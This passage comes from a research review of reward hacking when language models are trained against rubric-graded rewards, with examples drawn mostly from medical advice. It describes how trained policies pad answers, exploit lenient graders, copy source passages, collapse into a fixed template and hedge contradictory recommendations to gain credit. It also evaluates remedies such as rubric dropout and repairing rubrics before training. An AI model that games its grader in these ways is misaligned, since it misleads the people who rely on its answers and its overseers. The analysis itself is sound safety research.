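The paper's table of counts gives slightly different percentages from the headline figures, probably because of how ties are counted. The table leaves out 68 of the 500 prompts because at least one of the two comparisons ended in a tie. Of the other 432, the trained policy won 373 with the rubric (86.3 per cent) and the original won 355 without it (82.2 per cent). The difference doesn't change the conclusion. On 304 of the 432 prompts (70 per cent), the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

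The models in the rubric-free comparison also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the average ratings changed from the original policy to the trained one, first on the medical test prompts and then on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
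| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The HealthBench result is much weaker. The trained policy won 487 of 718 untied comparisons (68 per cent) when judged with the rubric, while the original won 407 (57 per cent) when judged without it. On a third of the prompts, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it. Answers also grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

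Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That balance could explain the verdicts given with the rubric, but not the shorter answers or the milder rubric-free ratings, because the policy never trained on HealthBench, so its rubrics can't have influenced the answers. The difference more likely comes from the questions. A separate run on science prompts also ended closer to parity, with the trained policy winning 37.6 per cent of rubric-free comparisons and its overall rating falling by only 0.31.

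### Could the longer answers be more useful?

A parent worried about a fever might be glad of an answer that covers dosage, fluids, warning signs and when to call a doctor, and the trained policy's answers were rated more complete in the rubric-free comparisons. But the instructions for those comparisons also favoured brevity. Conciseness was one of the five qualities to rate, and the models doing the rating were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of the preference for the original policy was therefore built into the comparison.

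The scale for factual correctness has a similar effect because it depends on the number of false claims, not their share. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, one with three or four gets a 3, and one with five or more gets a 1. If an answer triples in length at the same error rate, its rating falls.

For medical advice, though, counting errors seems right. A parent who reads one wrong dose among thirty correct facts may still give that dose. Relevance also fell, which is evidence against the idea that the extra text helped. So the evidence that quality declined is fairly good, but the size of the decline depends on how much weight a reader gives completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the reference models against human experts only on individual criteria, not on these overall comparisons.

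Clinicians don't seem to try to cover everything. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, the expert panel's answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical models. Experts may write less for a benchmark than they would say to a patient, but the trained policy's answers, at roughly 900 words, were nearly ten times as long as the panel's.

### Penalising length and errors

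The simplest remedy is to penalize length. HealthBench has a length-adjusted score that subtracts points in proportion to an answer's length beyond 2,000 characters, and this adjustment can reverse a ranking. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), KMed-31B, a medical model whose later training had no explicit length limit, averages about 4,100 characters per answer on the hard version of HealthBench, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol. Its adjusted score is 25.3, and GPT-5.6-sol's is 41.2. The lengths imply unadjusted scores of about 42 and 39, so KMed-31B was ahead before the adjustment.

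A length penalty can also remove content that a patient needs. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system built from several cooperating models, reports that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst on HealthBench Professional because they omitted required content. But in the same system, a moderate cap of 3,000 characters reduced the average length from 4,383 to 2,789, and the score rose slightly, from 0.617 to 0.627.

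Another approach changes how the points add up. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, so extra coverage can't make up for the failure. *V-Rubrics* (2026) applies a similar veto when the grader confirms an error that the rubric warns against.

Suppose the answer in the invented example has already earned 40 points, and a noticed error cancels all of them. One more claim would still gain 0.50 points on average, but it would now lose about 3, so padding would lower the expected score. However, a good answer would also lose all its points if the grader flagged an error that wasn't there. Such a veto can also only apply to errors that some criterion covers.

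### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find missing criteria before training starts. One example is a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The initial rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full marks.

The RubricArmor system searches for answers that meet every criterion in a rubric but fail the task. In each round, one language model tries to write such an answer and describes its flaw. If the grader gives the answer full marks, a separate judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the flaw is real and serious. If so, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three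 in a row without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The better answer scored higher 77.1 per cent of the time under the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1 per cent under the initial rubrics and 74.0 per cent under rubrics made with the method from *Chasing the Tail*. The gain was smaller when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers (71.7 per cent), or wrote answers without trying to make them bad (72.8 per cent).

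The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics. On JudgeBench, one of the test suites, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66. This is encouraging because longer rubrics would have given the policy a new incentive to pad its answers.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but part of the improvement came from length. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, they raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 27.7 to 39.6 per cent. Its length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.9 to 33.6. *Chasing the Tail*'s rubrics gave a slightly higher raw win rate, 40.0, but a lower corrected one, 31.9. For the smallest model, correcting for length barely changed RubricArmor's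 gain.

The trained policies also improved on the hard version of HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in their training. Yang and colleagues describe these results as indirect evidence that their method reduces gaming.

The method also depends on the attacking model generating the right flaws and the judge detecting them. A mistake by the judge can end up in the rubric. If a repair adds a criterion that checks only which continent Paris is in, a response that gets the city's population wrong will still receive full marks.

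## Which near misses does a grader accept as a match?

Padding raises the score by meeting more criteria. An answer can also earn credit for a criterion it doesn't meet if it comes close enough for the grader to accept it. The crudest checks only search for certain words. A language model should do better because it can take meaning into account, but it may also accept an answer that covers only half of a criterion or merely mentions the right topic.

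### Matching words

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sample criteria for a request to introduce reinforcement learning. An answer earns 6 points for explaining the key elements (agent, environment and reward) and 3 for a step-by-step analysis. It loses 7 if it confuses the roles of environment and reward. The paper's formula, like HealthBench's, divides the answer's total by the positive points available, here 9.

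Suppose an answer reads, in full, "Reinforcement learning has an agent, an environment and a reward." A program that searched for the words "agent", "environment" and "reward" would award it 6 points, a score of 0.67, although it explains nothing. The program would give the same score to "The agent acts inside the reward and collects the environment", which should score −0.78. Zhou and colleagues have a language model decide separately whether each criterion is true of the answer, which should catch both problems.

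Rewards based on matching words caused problems long before rubrics. ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference written by a person. *Ask to Learn* (2019), a paper on generating questions, warns that models rewarded on such measures often overfit to them, raising their scores while their writing gets worse. It cites a human evaluation in which Hosking and Riedel found that several of these rewards agreed poorly with people's judgments of generated questions. But it also cites a project that improved both ROUGE and human ratings by combining reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training.

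Using a language model as the grader doesn't fully remove the problem of repeated words. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B repeated short sequences of words, and the score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training on rubric rewards. The paper's own method, which starts with easier material and rewards answers for winning comparisons with other answers, brought the score down to 7.52, but the result doesn't show which of these two changes helped. The rise under ordinary rubric rewards is modest, and it could come from prose that is repetitive in general rather than from repeating a criterion's words.

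### Copying the source

Copying is another easy way to match. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers want the passages to support every sentence of the answer, so some use the share of supported sentences as a reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows how a policy can raise that share by copying sentences from the passages. The reward in these experiments used a program, not a rubric, to check for support, so the results are only an analogy for rubric-graded training.

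The incentive is easy to calculate. The paper found that the checker judged the model's own sentences unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones. Suppose it rejects 10 per cent of copied sentences and 35 per cent of original ones. If *c* is the share of sentences that the policy copies, the expected reward is

$$0.90\,c+0.65\,(1-c)=0.65+0.25\,c$$

Copying more always raises the reward, whether or not the copied sentences answer the question. The reward is also a proportion, so a policy can write less without lowering it. After GRPO training on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that need long answers, Qwen3.5-9B copied heavily and almost stopped writing its own sentences. A rubric with many criteria that check for required facts would at least discourage very short answers, but it could still reward copying if the passages happened to contain those facts.

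The paper reports that penalising either copying or drift from the starting model only moved the policy to other shortcuts. It proposes a reward that credits a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the passages support it, and it adds something to the question. The last condition matters because a sentence that only restates the question is original and hard to fault. With this reward, the model copied less and wrote more supported sentences of its own, according to a checker that was not used in training.

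### Six ways to over-credit an answer

The best evidence on how language models misapply rubrics comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who collected 53,447 cases of over-crediting, in which the training grader credited a criterion that all three reference models rejected. The cases came from four training runs, one for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals during training, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts per subject. Because the prompts were repeated, the same criterion could appear several times, at different points in training or in different runs.

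The table shows the share of cases for each type of error, with invented criteria and answers about the toddler's fever as examples. In each example, the grader wrongly marks the criterion as met.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial satisfaction** | **36.0%** | | |
| Missing part | 32.9% | Gives a paracetamol dose by weight and the minimum time between doses | "Give 15 mg per kilogram." |
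| Incomplete list | 3.1% | Explains at least three signs of dehydration | Explains dry lips and fewer wet nappies |
| **Implied content counted as stated** | **34.6%** | | |
| Inferred statement | 17.9% | States that children should not take aspirin | "Use only medicines made for children." |
| Missing support | 16.6% | Advises against cold baths because shivering can raise body temperature | "Don't put her in a cold bath." |
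| **Imprecise matching** | **29.4%** | | |
| Substituted concept | 8.3% | Recommends measuring her temperature with a thermometer | "Feel her forehead every few hours." |
| Topic match only | 21.1% | States that a rash that does not fade under pressure needs emergency care | "Rashes are common with viral fevers." |

Mahmoud and colleagues print four of the six smaller shares, and the figures for incomplete lists and substituted concepts follow by subtraction.

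The shares count these errors equally, although some are much worse than others. A parent who reads "use only medicines made for children" will probably avoid aspirin anyway, so the grader's inference does little harm. But the sentence about rashes could reassure a parent whose child has meningitis, and it would still earn credit for a criterion meant to prevent that.

Graders' most common error is accepting an answer that lacks part of what a criterion requires, even though the grading instructions forbid partial credit. In the medical rubrics, criteria that ask for a list carry 17.9 per cent of the weight, yet incomplete lists make up only about 3 per cent of the errors. Graders may be good at counting items, and the exception for lists introduced by "such as" also means that many short lists should be accepted.

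### How reliable are the labels?

Language models did the labelling as well as the grading. For each case, GPT-5.4 was given the criterion, the training grader's explanation for accepting it, and the three reference models' explanations for rejecting it. It then wrote one sentence on what the grader had failed to enforce, leaving out the subject matter. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into the six types, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each case to one of them or to "other". The three main shares add up to 100 per cent, so "other" was either hardly used or left out of the totals.

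The paper does not report a human check of the labels. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three reference models, so its own verdicts were part of the disagreements it was explaining. The reference models are sometimes wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, their unanimous rejections matched the experts' verdicts with a score of about 80, where 100 would be perfect agreement. An expert would probably agree with the training grader in some of the 53,447 cases.

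The types also overlap. The sample sentences for inferred statements and substituted concepts both describe a grader that accepted "broad plausibility" in place of an exact characterisation. Missing support is hard to distinguish from partial satisfaction, since a criterion that asks for advice and a reason has two parts. Counting it as partial satisfaction would raise that group's share from 36.0 to 52.6 per cent of cases, so the near-even split between the three main groups depends partly on how Mahmoud and colleagues defined the types.

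### Why the mix hardly changed

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the six types were nearly identical. Those proportions also barely changed between medicine and science, or between the start and end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more of the same errors, and that the pattern reflects fundamental limits of rubric grading more than the weaknesses of a particular model.

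The first conclusion seems right at the level of the six types. If the kinds of error are already present before training, developers can look for them in the untrained policy's answers and fix the worst criteria first. But the labels could miss important changes within a type. GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave out all content, so if the policy switched from earning false credit with vague remarks about rashes to earning it with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor, both could appear as topic matches.

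The claim about fundamental limits goes too far. Three other models rejected each case in the collection using the same rubric and instructions, so a language model can avoid these errors, at least in individual cases. Both training graders also come from OpenAI and used rubrics from the same collection, in which about half of the medical weight is on specific assertions. Such criteria give any careless grader many chances to accept a vague statement in place of an exact one. Graders from other companies, or rubrics with simpler criteria, might produce a different mix of errors.

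### Splitting compound criteria

An obvious remedy for partial satisfaction is to split each compound criterion into its parts, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. They did try grading each criterion in isolation instead of all at once, and on medical answers this changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. So the grader's errors on compound criteria probably don't come mainly from seeing too many other criteria at once. The result is little evidence about whether splitting would help, because a compound criterion graded in isolation still has both halves in the same question.

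To see what splitting would change, suppose the criterion that asks for a paracetamol dose and the time between doses is worth 4 points. Let *r* be the probability that the grader wrongly accepts an answer with only one of the two. After splitting, each half is worth 2 points, and for simplicity we assume the grader makes no mistakes on the halves.

| Answer contains | Expected points, compound | Points, split |
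|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 | 0 |
| One half | 4*r* | 2 |
| Both halves | 4 | 4 |

Adding the missing half gains 4(1 − *r*) points on average with the compound criterion and always gains 2 with the split version. Splitting therefore strengthens the incentive to finish only if *r* is above one half, meaning that the grader accepts most half-complete answers. If the grader accepts fewer than half of them, splitting weakens the incentive. Splitting may still help a small policy that rarely writes both halves, because the policy can then learn them one at a time.

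Splitting also means that half an answer earns partial credit. That is fine for two independent facts, but a parent who is told the dose without the time between doses could give too much. To avoid this, the grader could judge each half separately, and the program that adds up the points could award the 4 points only if both are present. This keeps the original standard and makes it harder for the grader to overlook a missing half. But it requires more verdicts, and an answer would lose all 4 points if the grader wrongly rejected either half.

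Some criteria lose their meaning when split. An example is the criterion that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. If separate criteria covered each increase, an answer that got the comparison backwards would earn full marks. Criteria that require a distinction or a cause have the same problem, because the required content is the connection between the parts.

Even perfect splitting would leave many errors, because inferred statements and imprecise matches make up about 47 per cent of the cases and can occur when a criterion has only one part. For inferred statements, it may be better to make the grader quote its evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) does this when regrading answers that contain claims to satisfy their rubric. The grader must quote supporting text for each content criterion it marks as met, and the answer loses the credit if the quotation is missing, is only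 a heading, or is only a request for an answer.

In the aspirin example, the grader would have no sentence about aspirin to quote. It could still quote "Use only medicines made for children" as evidence, but a second check could compare that quotation with the criterion and reject it. Imprecise matches are harder to catch this way because the answer contains a sentence on the right subject. For example, a grader that accepts "Feel her forehead" as advice to use a thermometer can quote that sentence word for word.

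## Why do answers to different questions turn into one template?

A criterion like "well-organised" appears in the rubrics for thousands of prompts, and a layout that satisfies it on one prompt will usually satisfy it on the rest, so training reinforces the same layout whatever the question. A vague sentence about rashes, by contrast, can earn false credit only on questions where a rash might matter. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on rubrics with such general criteria until their answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. They also tested leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step, a remedy that takes little compute.

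### How rubrics ask for a layout

A policy can meet a criterion like "well-organised" on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary. Yang and colleagues would prefer criteria specific to each prompt, but they consider this hard to do across a whole training set. Their science set alone has 29,418 prompts with about 27 criteria each, or nearly 800,000 criteria in total.

Some of the published criteria explicitly specify a layout. For a question about how likely a die is to show a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of five, the rubric rewards at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. For a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, the rubric rewards a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical terms used at least twice each. A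 grader that credits these features is following the rubric correctly, so a better grader would not discourage them.

Layout is also easy to produce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can score the same as a reminder to drink fluids. A small policy may often get the emergency decision wrong, but it can add a reminder or a heading to almost any answer.

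The evidence on whether policies learn format before content is mixed. *Autorubric* (2026) used rubric rewards on 402 instruction-following prompts. Style, phrasing and format criteria gained most, while some content and factual criteria stayed unresolved. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, style criteria gained only 5.7 points, perhaps because the policy already met more than half of them at the start.

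### Training without a remedy

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, the model being trained answered a separate set of test questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. Claude costs 20 to 25 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

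Separate policies were trained for medicine and science. The medical policies were trained on RubricHub-Medical, whose rubrics average about 30 criteria, and tested on the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard. The science policies were trained on RubricHub-Science and tested on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics. RubricHub-Science draws on ResearchQA, so the reported ResearchQA results cover only the 368 test questions that don't appear in the training data.

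In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, both graders' scores rose at first. The reference grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72 per cent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference grader's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600. Neither decline showed in the training reward, which averaged 98.0 per cent in medicine and 94.8 per cent in science between steps 400 and 600.

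If the reference grader were merely stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not fall while the other grader's rose. Yang and colleagues accept that this argument fails if the reference grader's errors change as the policy changes. For example, Claude might mark down templated answers even when they contain the required facts. But almost all the disagreement ran in one direction. At step 600 of the medical run, the two graders disagreed on 44 per cent of the criteria they checked. GPT-4o-mini alone gave credit on 41.5 per cent of all the criteria checked, and Claude alone on 2.5 per cent.

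Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, so some of the lost score may come from answers that were cut off before covering the required material. The published results do not separate this from the effect of the template.

They also don't measure how similar the answers to different questions became. The numerical evidence is entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is as it writes each token. In science, entropy averaged 0.295 without the remedy and 0.347 with it. The untreated policy had therefore become more predictable, but a predictable policy can still answer each question differently.

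*RAGEN-2* makes this distinction for the reasoning that agents write before they act. It splits the variety of a model's text into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

*X* is the prompt and *Z* is the text. *H*(*Z* | *X*) measures the variety among texts written for the same prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Z*) measures how much the text depends on the prompt. In what the paper calls template collapse, *H*(*Z* | *X*) stays high while *I*(*X*; *Z*) falls towards zero, so the model produces many versions of the same boilerplate whatever the prompt. Entropy measurements can't detect this because they only capture variety within a prompt.

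A better test than entropy is to guess which prompt most likely produced a given text. If the text were fully templated, a guess among 64 prompts would be right only 1.6 per cent of the time. In the paper's experiments, one measure of dependence on the prompt had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. A similar test on rubric-trained answers would show how far they had turned into one template.

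### Dropping criteria at random

Under Rubric Dropout, the training grader still judges every criterion. A program then discards a random fraction *f* of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

As before, *w<sub>k</sub>* is a criterion's weight and *g<sub>k</sub>* is the grader's verdict. The mask *m<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the program keeps the criterion and 0 if the program drops it. The program draws a new mask for each prompt at each step. Masking needs no extra calls to the grader. The tests always use the full rubric.

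Suppose the fever rubric has six equally weighted criteria: emergency symptoms, the paracetamol dose, fluids, when to call a doctor, clear headings and a closing summary. A rambling answer covers the four medical points but has no headings or summary. A tidy answer has headings and a summary but covers only fluids and when to call a doctor. Both meet four criteria, so they score equally on the full rubric, but if a mask keeps only three criteria, either answer can score higher.

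| Criteria that count | Rambling answer | Tidy answer |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Symptoms, dose, when to call | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Fluids, headings, summary | 1/3 | 3/3 |

All 16 answers to a prompt share one mask. If each answer had its own mask, two identical copies of the rambling answer could score 3/3 and 1/3, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other. Sharing the mask also gives every answer the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO rescales the scores.

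### Near-duplicate criteria

Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. The rubric on nursemaid's elbow has three criteria about the injury becoming rarer after age five. One rewards stating this fact, another rewards explaining it, and the third rewards including the "Upper Age Limit" section that restates it. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, it drops all three one time in eight. The rest of the time, a passage on the upper age limit can still earn points.

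Dropping each criterion independently with probability *f* removes all *r* duplicates with probability *f<sup>r</sup>*. The chance is slightly lower if the program always drops a fixed number of criteria, and is one in ten when it drops exactly 8 of this rubric's 16. Block dropout groups similar criteria and keeps or drops each group as a unit, which raises the probability to *f*, here one half.

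Yang and colleagues form the blocks once, before training. A text-embedding model represents each criterion as a list of numbers, and a program links any two criteria whose similarity is at least 0.62. Linked criteria form a block, but the program splits any block that contains more than about 40 per cent of the rubric into single criteria. The grouping can miss overlaps. Two criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric both require the peak age of two to three years, but they ended up in different blocks, so dropping one block can leave the same requirement active in the other.

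Independent dropout has less effect than you would expect from its rate, because criteria overlap. On saved science answers to eight prompts, independently dropping half the criteria removed only 20 per cent of the variation in reward. The estimate for block dropout was about 30 per cent.

### How much it helped

The table shows the reference grader's scores, in per cent. Apart from the peaks, they are averages over steps 400 to 600. The last column shows how many points block dropout gained over independent dropout, with both at 50 per cent.

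| Test | Parameters | Peak, no dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Added by blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
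| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest science model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30 per cent dropout and 16.4 with 50 per cent. The runs with 50 per cent dropout stayed ahead when Yang and colleagues extended training from about 1.3 passes through the data to two.

In medicine, dropout hardly changed the peaks. The largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent without dropout and 31.5 per cent with 50 per cent dropout. Stopping the no-dropout run near step 240 would therefore have given a better policy than training with dropout for 600 steps. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford a strong grader to detect when the peak has passed.

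The gains were largest on criteria that require substance, which fits the idea that untreated policies had replaced content with layout. With 50 per cent dropout, the largest medical model's pass rate for considering the patient's context rose from 31.3 to 44.0 per cent, while its pass rate on communication criteria barely changed. In science, pass rates rose from 41.9 to 55.9 per cent on criteria requiring comparisons, but only from 59.5 to 63.4 per cent on those requiring examples.

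However, nearly every condition had only one training run, and the one exception, dropout with the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, gives reason for caution. The two runs with independent 50 per cent dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the untreated run averaged 23.2. The table's gain of 3.0 points comes from the first dropout run, and the second shows no gain. The two block-dropout runs averaged 25.1 and 25.9. The table's +2.8 for block over independent dropout compares the second run of each, and comparing the first runs gives −1.1.

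Two runs with the same settings differed by 3.1 points, more than any gain from independent dropout in medicine. The largest science model's gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points are stronger evidence, although nobody has measured how much the science runs vary.

Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30 to 50 per cent of criteria, based on results from the largest medical model. Its average was 28.2 without dropout, 28.7 with 20 per cent dropout, 29.2 with 30, 28.5 with 40, 30.1 with 50 and 27.7 with 60. They suggest that dropping 60 per cent leaves too few criteria to cover the different aspects of quality. That is plausible, but the result at 60 per cent is only half a point below no dropout, and the result at 40 per cent is hardly better than no dropout. These results are not enough to identify the best rate precisely.

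### Why reweighting did worse

Another way to change the reward is to give more weight to the criteria that the policy can currently learn from. A criterion has no effect on GRPO's update if all the answers in a group meet it or none do. *RuACT* (2026) found, while training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, that every answer met the criterion in 35.7 per cent of observations and none did in 25.2 per cent, which left less than 40 per cent to guide training.

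*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, which shifts weight during training towards criteria that distinguish the policy's answers from one another. The paper reports that POW3R beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

When Yang and colleagues tried POW3R on the largest medical model, it did worse than ordinary training. The reference grader's score averaged 27.0 per cent, against 28.2 without any intervention, and was lower at every checkpoint they compared. The score peaked at 31.0 per cent, which was about normal, so the difference came from the later decline. The POW3R run also had the highest share of over-credited criteria in the comparison, at 42.2 per cent.

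They suggest that POW3R put more weight on the criteria that the policy was learning to game. Suppose 8 of 16 answers contain a stock summary that the grader accepts as good organisation. The verdicts on that criterion then vary as much as they can, so its weight goes up. The weight on a dosing criterion would go up in the same way if half the answers gave the right dose, because the variance of the verdicts does not show whether they are correct. *RAGEN-2* got better results by training on the prompts whose rewards varied most, but its tasks included mathematics and running code, where a high reward is more likely to reflect real success.

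The comparison rests on a single POW3R run, which did not smooth the weights over time or balance them within categories, as the original method does. Tyagi is an author of both papers, which makes a careless implementation less likely. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 points, but on rubric scores, which can rise through gaming. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tried reweighting its medical rubrics. Scores on physicians' criteria not used in training ended at 25.3 with the new weights and 26.0 without them, both far below the untrained model's 54.1.

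### Does the noise explain the benefit?

In the fever example, the rambling and tidy answers tie under the full rubric, and they also tie on average over all possible masks. Dropout doesn't favour content over layout. On average it shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion, and GRPO's rescaling removes that change. Any benefit must therefore come from the randomness. If the program drops each criterion independently, the variance it adds to an answer's lead, before rescaling, is

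$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where *δ<sub>k</sub>* is the answer's verdict on criterion *k* minus the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers each lead their group by about 4 points. One meets a single 4-point criterion that hardly any other answer meets, and the other meets four such criteria worth 1 point each. With *f* = 0.5, the variances are about 4 and 1. The first answer's lead is either 4 points or nothing, while the second's is between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight.

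Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement, though they present this as motivation rather than an established mechanism. The idea comes from neuron dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

The argument seems weakest for the template itself. Each prompt has its own mask, so with 64 prompts in a training step, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and half the criteria dropped, about 32 prompts would still reward clear headings. The noise would largely average out for a habit that helps on every prompt, but not for a fact that matters for only one question. Dropout might therefore disrupt the learning of content more than the learning of layout.

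The science gains could still be real and have some other cause. One test would be to drop the generic layout criteria from every prompt in the same step, or delete them from the training rubrics, and see whether headers and placeholder lists still come to dominate the answers.

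## Does hedging win credit for contradictory criteria?

A template helps with criteria that appear in most rubrics, but other criteria depend on the case, such as whether a feverish toddler needs emergency care or can stay at home. A policy that can't predict which recommendation the rubric rewards can write both, and the grader may credit whichever one matches. Simple arithmetic shows that this can raise the reward, but there is little direct evidence that models learn to do this in training. The closest measurements are of medical disclaimers and vague answers.

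### Uncertainty, conditions and contradictions

Suppose a parent writes that her two-year-old has a fever and is sleepier than usual, and asks whether to go to hospital. Three quite different answers could all sound cautious.

| Kind of answer | Example | What the parent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | "Fever often makes children sleepy, but this can also be a sign of serious illness, and I can't tell which it is. Have her checked now." | Go to hospital |
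| Conditional advice | "If she is hard to wake, go to the emergency department. If she wakes easily and is drinking, look after her at home." | Try to wake her, then follow the matching instruction |
| Contradictory hedging | "She needs emergency care straight away. Care at home is enough." | Unclear |

The conditional answer mentions both hospital and home, but for different situations, whereas the contradictory answer recommends both for the same child in the same condition. A grader can tell them apart by checking whether an answer recommends incompatible actions for the same set of facts.

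Conditional advice can be evasive too. If the parent has already written that her daughter is hard to wake, the answer should tell her "go now" instead of giving her a list of conditions to work through. A grader can only notice this by comparing the answer with the prompt.

A criterion that only checks whether something is present, such as "recommends emergency care", makes contradictory answers hard to reject. An answer that recommends both emergency care and care at home literally meets it, so the fault lies in the criterion. If the criterion said "recommends emergency care rather than care at home", giving that answer credit would be a grading error.

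### When hedging pays

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the rubric rewards emergency care and a 40 per cent chance that it rewards care at home, and that a credited answer scores 1 point. A policy that recommends only emergency care scores 0.6 on average. Recommending both scores 0.9 on average if the grader credits such answers nine times in ten, but only 0.3 if it credits them three times in ten. Hedging scores higher on average whenever the grader credits it more often than the policy's best guess is right.

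*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses rewards that are either 0 or 1. In this setting, training maximises the probability that the grader accepts an answer, averaged over prompts, so an error that the grader accepts earns the same reward as a correct answer.

The incentive to hedge depends on how sure the policy is of its answer. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure on half of its prompts and 60 per cent sure on the rest. With the more lenient grader, always committing scores 0.775 on average, always hedging scores 0.9, and hedging only on the uncertain prompts scores highest, at 0.925. Anyone who only counted how often the policy hedged could mistake this selective hedging for honest caution.

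Hedging could also stop the policy from learning which action suits a given case. If every answer to a prompt recommends both actions and gets credit, the criterion no longer affects the update, so it gives no advantage to an answer that chooses correctly.

Some rubrics penalise contradictions. Mahmoud and colleagues give an example of a criterion that requires an answer to contain no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions. But such criteria carry little weight in their medical rubrics, and the trained policy earned only about 1.4 points in every 100 from them. If the recommendation is worth 10 points, hedging gains 3 points on average under the lenient grader, more than twice what the policy could lose on correctness.

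The incentive to hedge is stronger if the rubric contradicts itself. Suppose one criterion rewards recommending emergency care and another rewards reassuring the parent that home care is enough. An answer that commits to one recommendation can meet only one criterion, so a model can earn more credit by giving both. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing rubrics, tests for conflicting requirements only within a single criterion, so it would miss this conflict.

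### What experiments have measured

A limited literature search found no experiment that measures how often graders credit contradictory recommendations, or how they treat an answer that offers several final results. It also found none that tracks whether contradictions become more common during training. The calculation above therefore lacks its most important number, the share of contradictory answers that a real grader accepts. That share should be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could write answers that give both the recommendation a criterion requires and its opposite, then count how many the grader credits.

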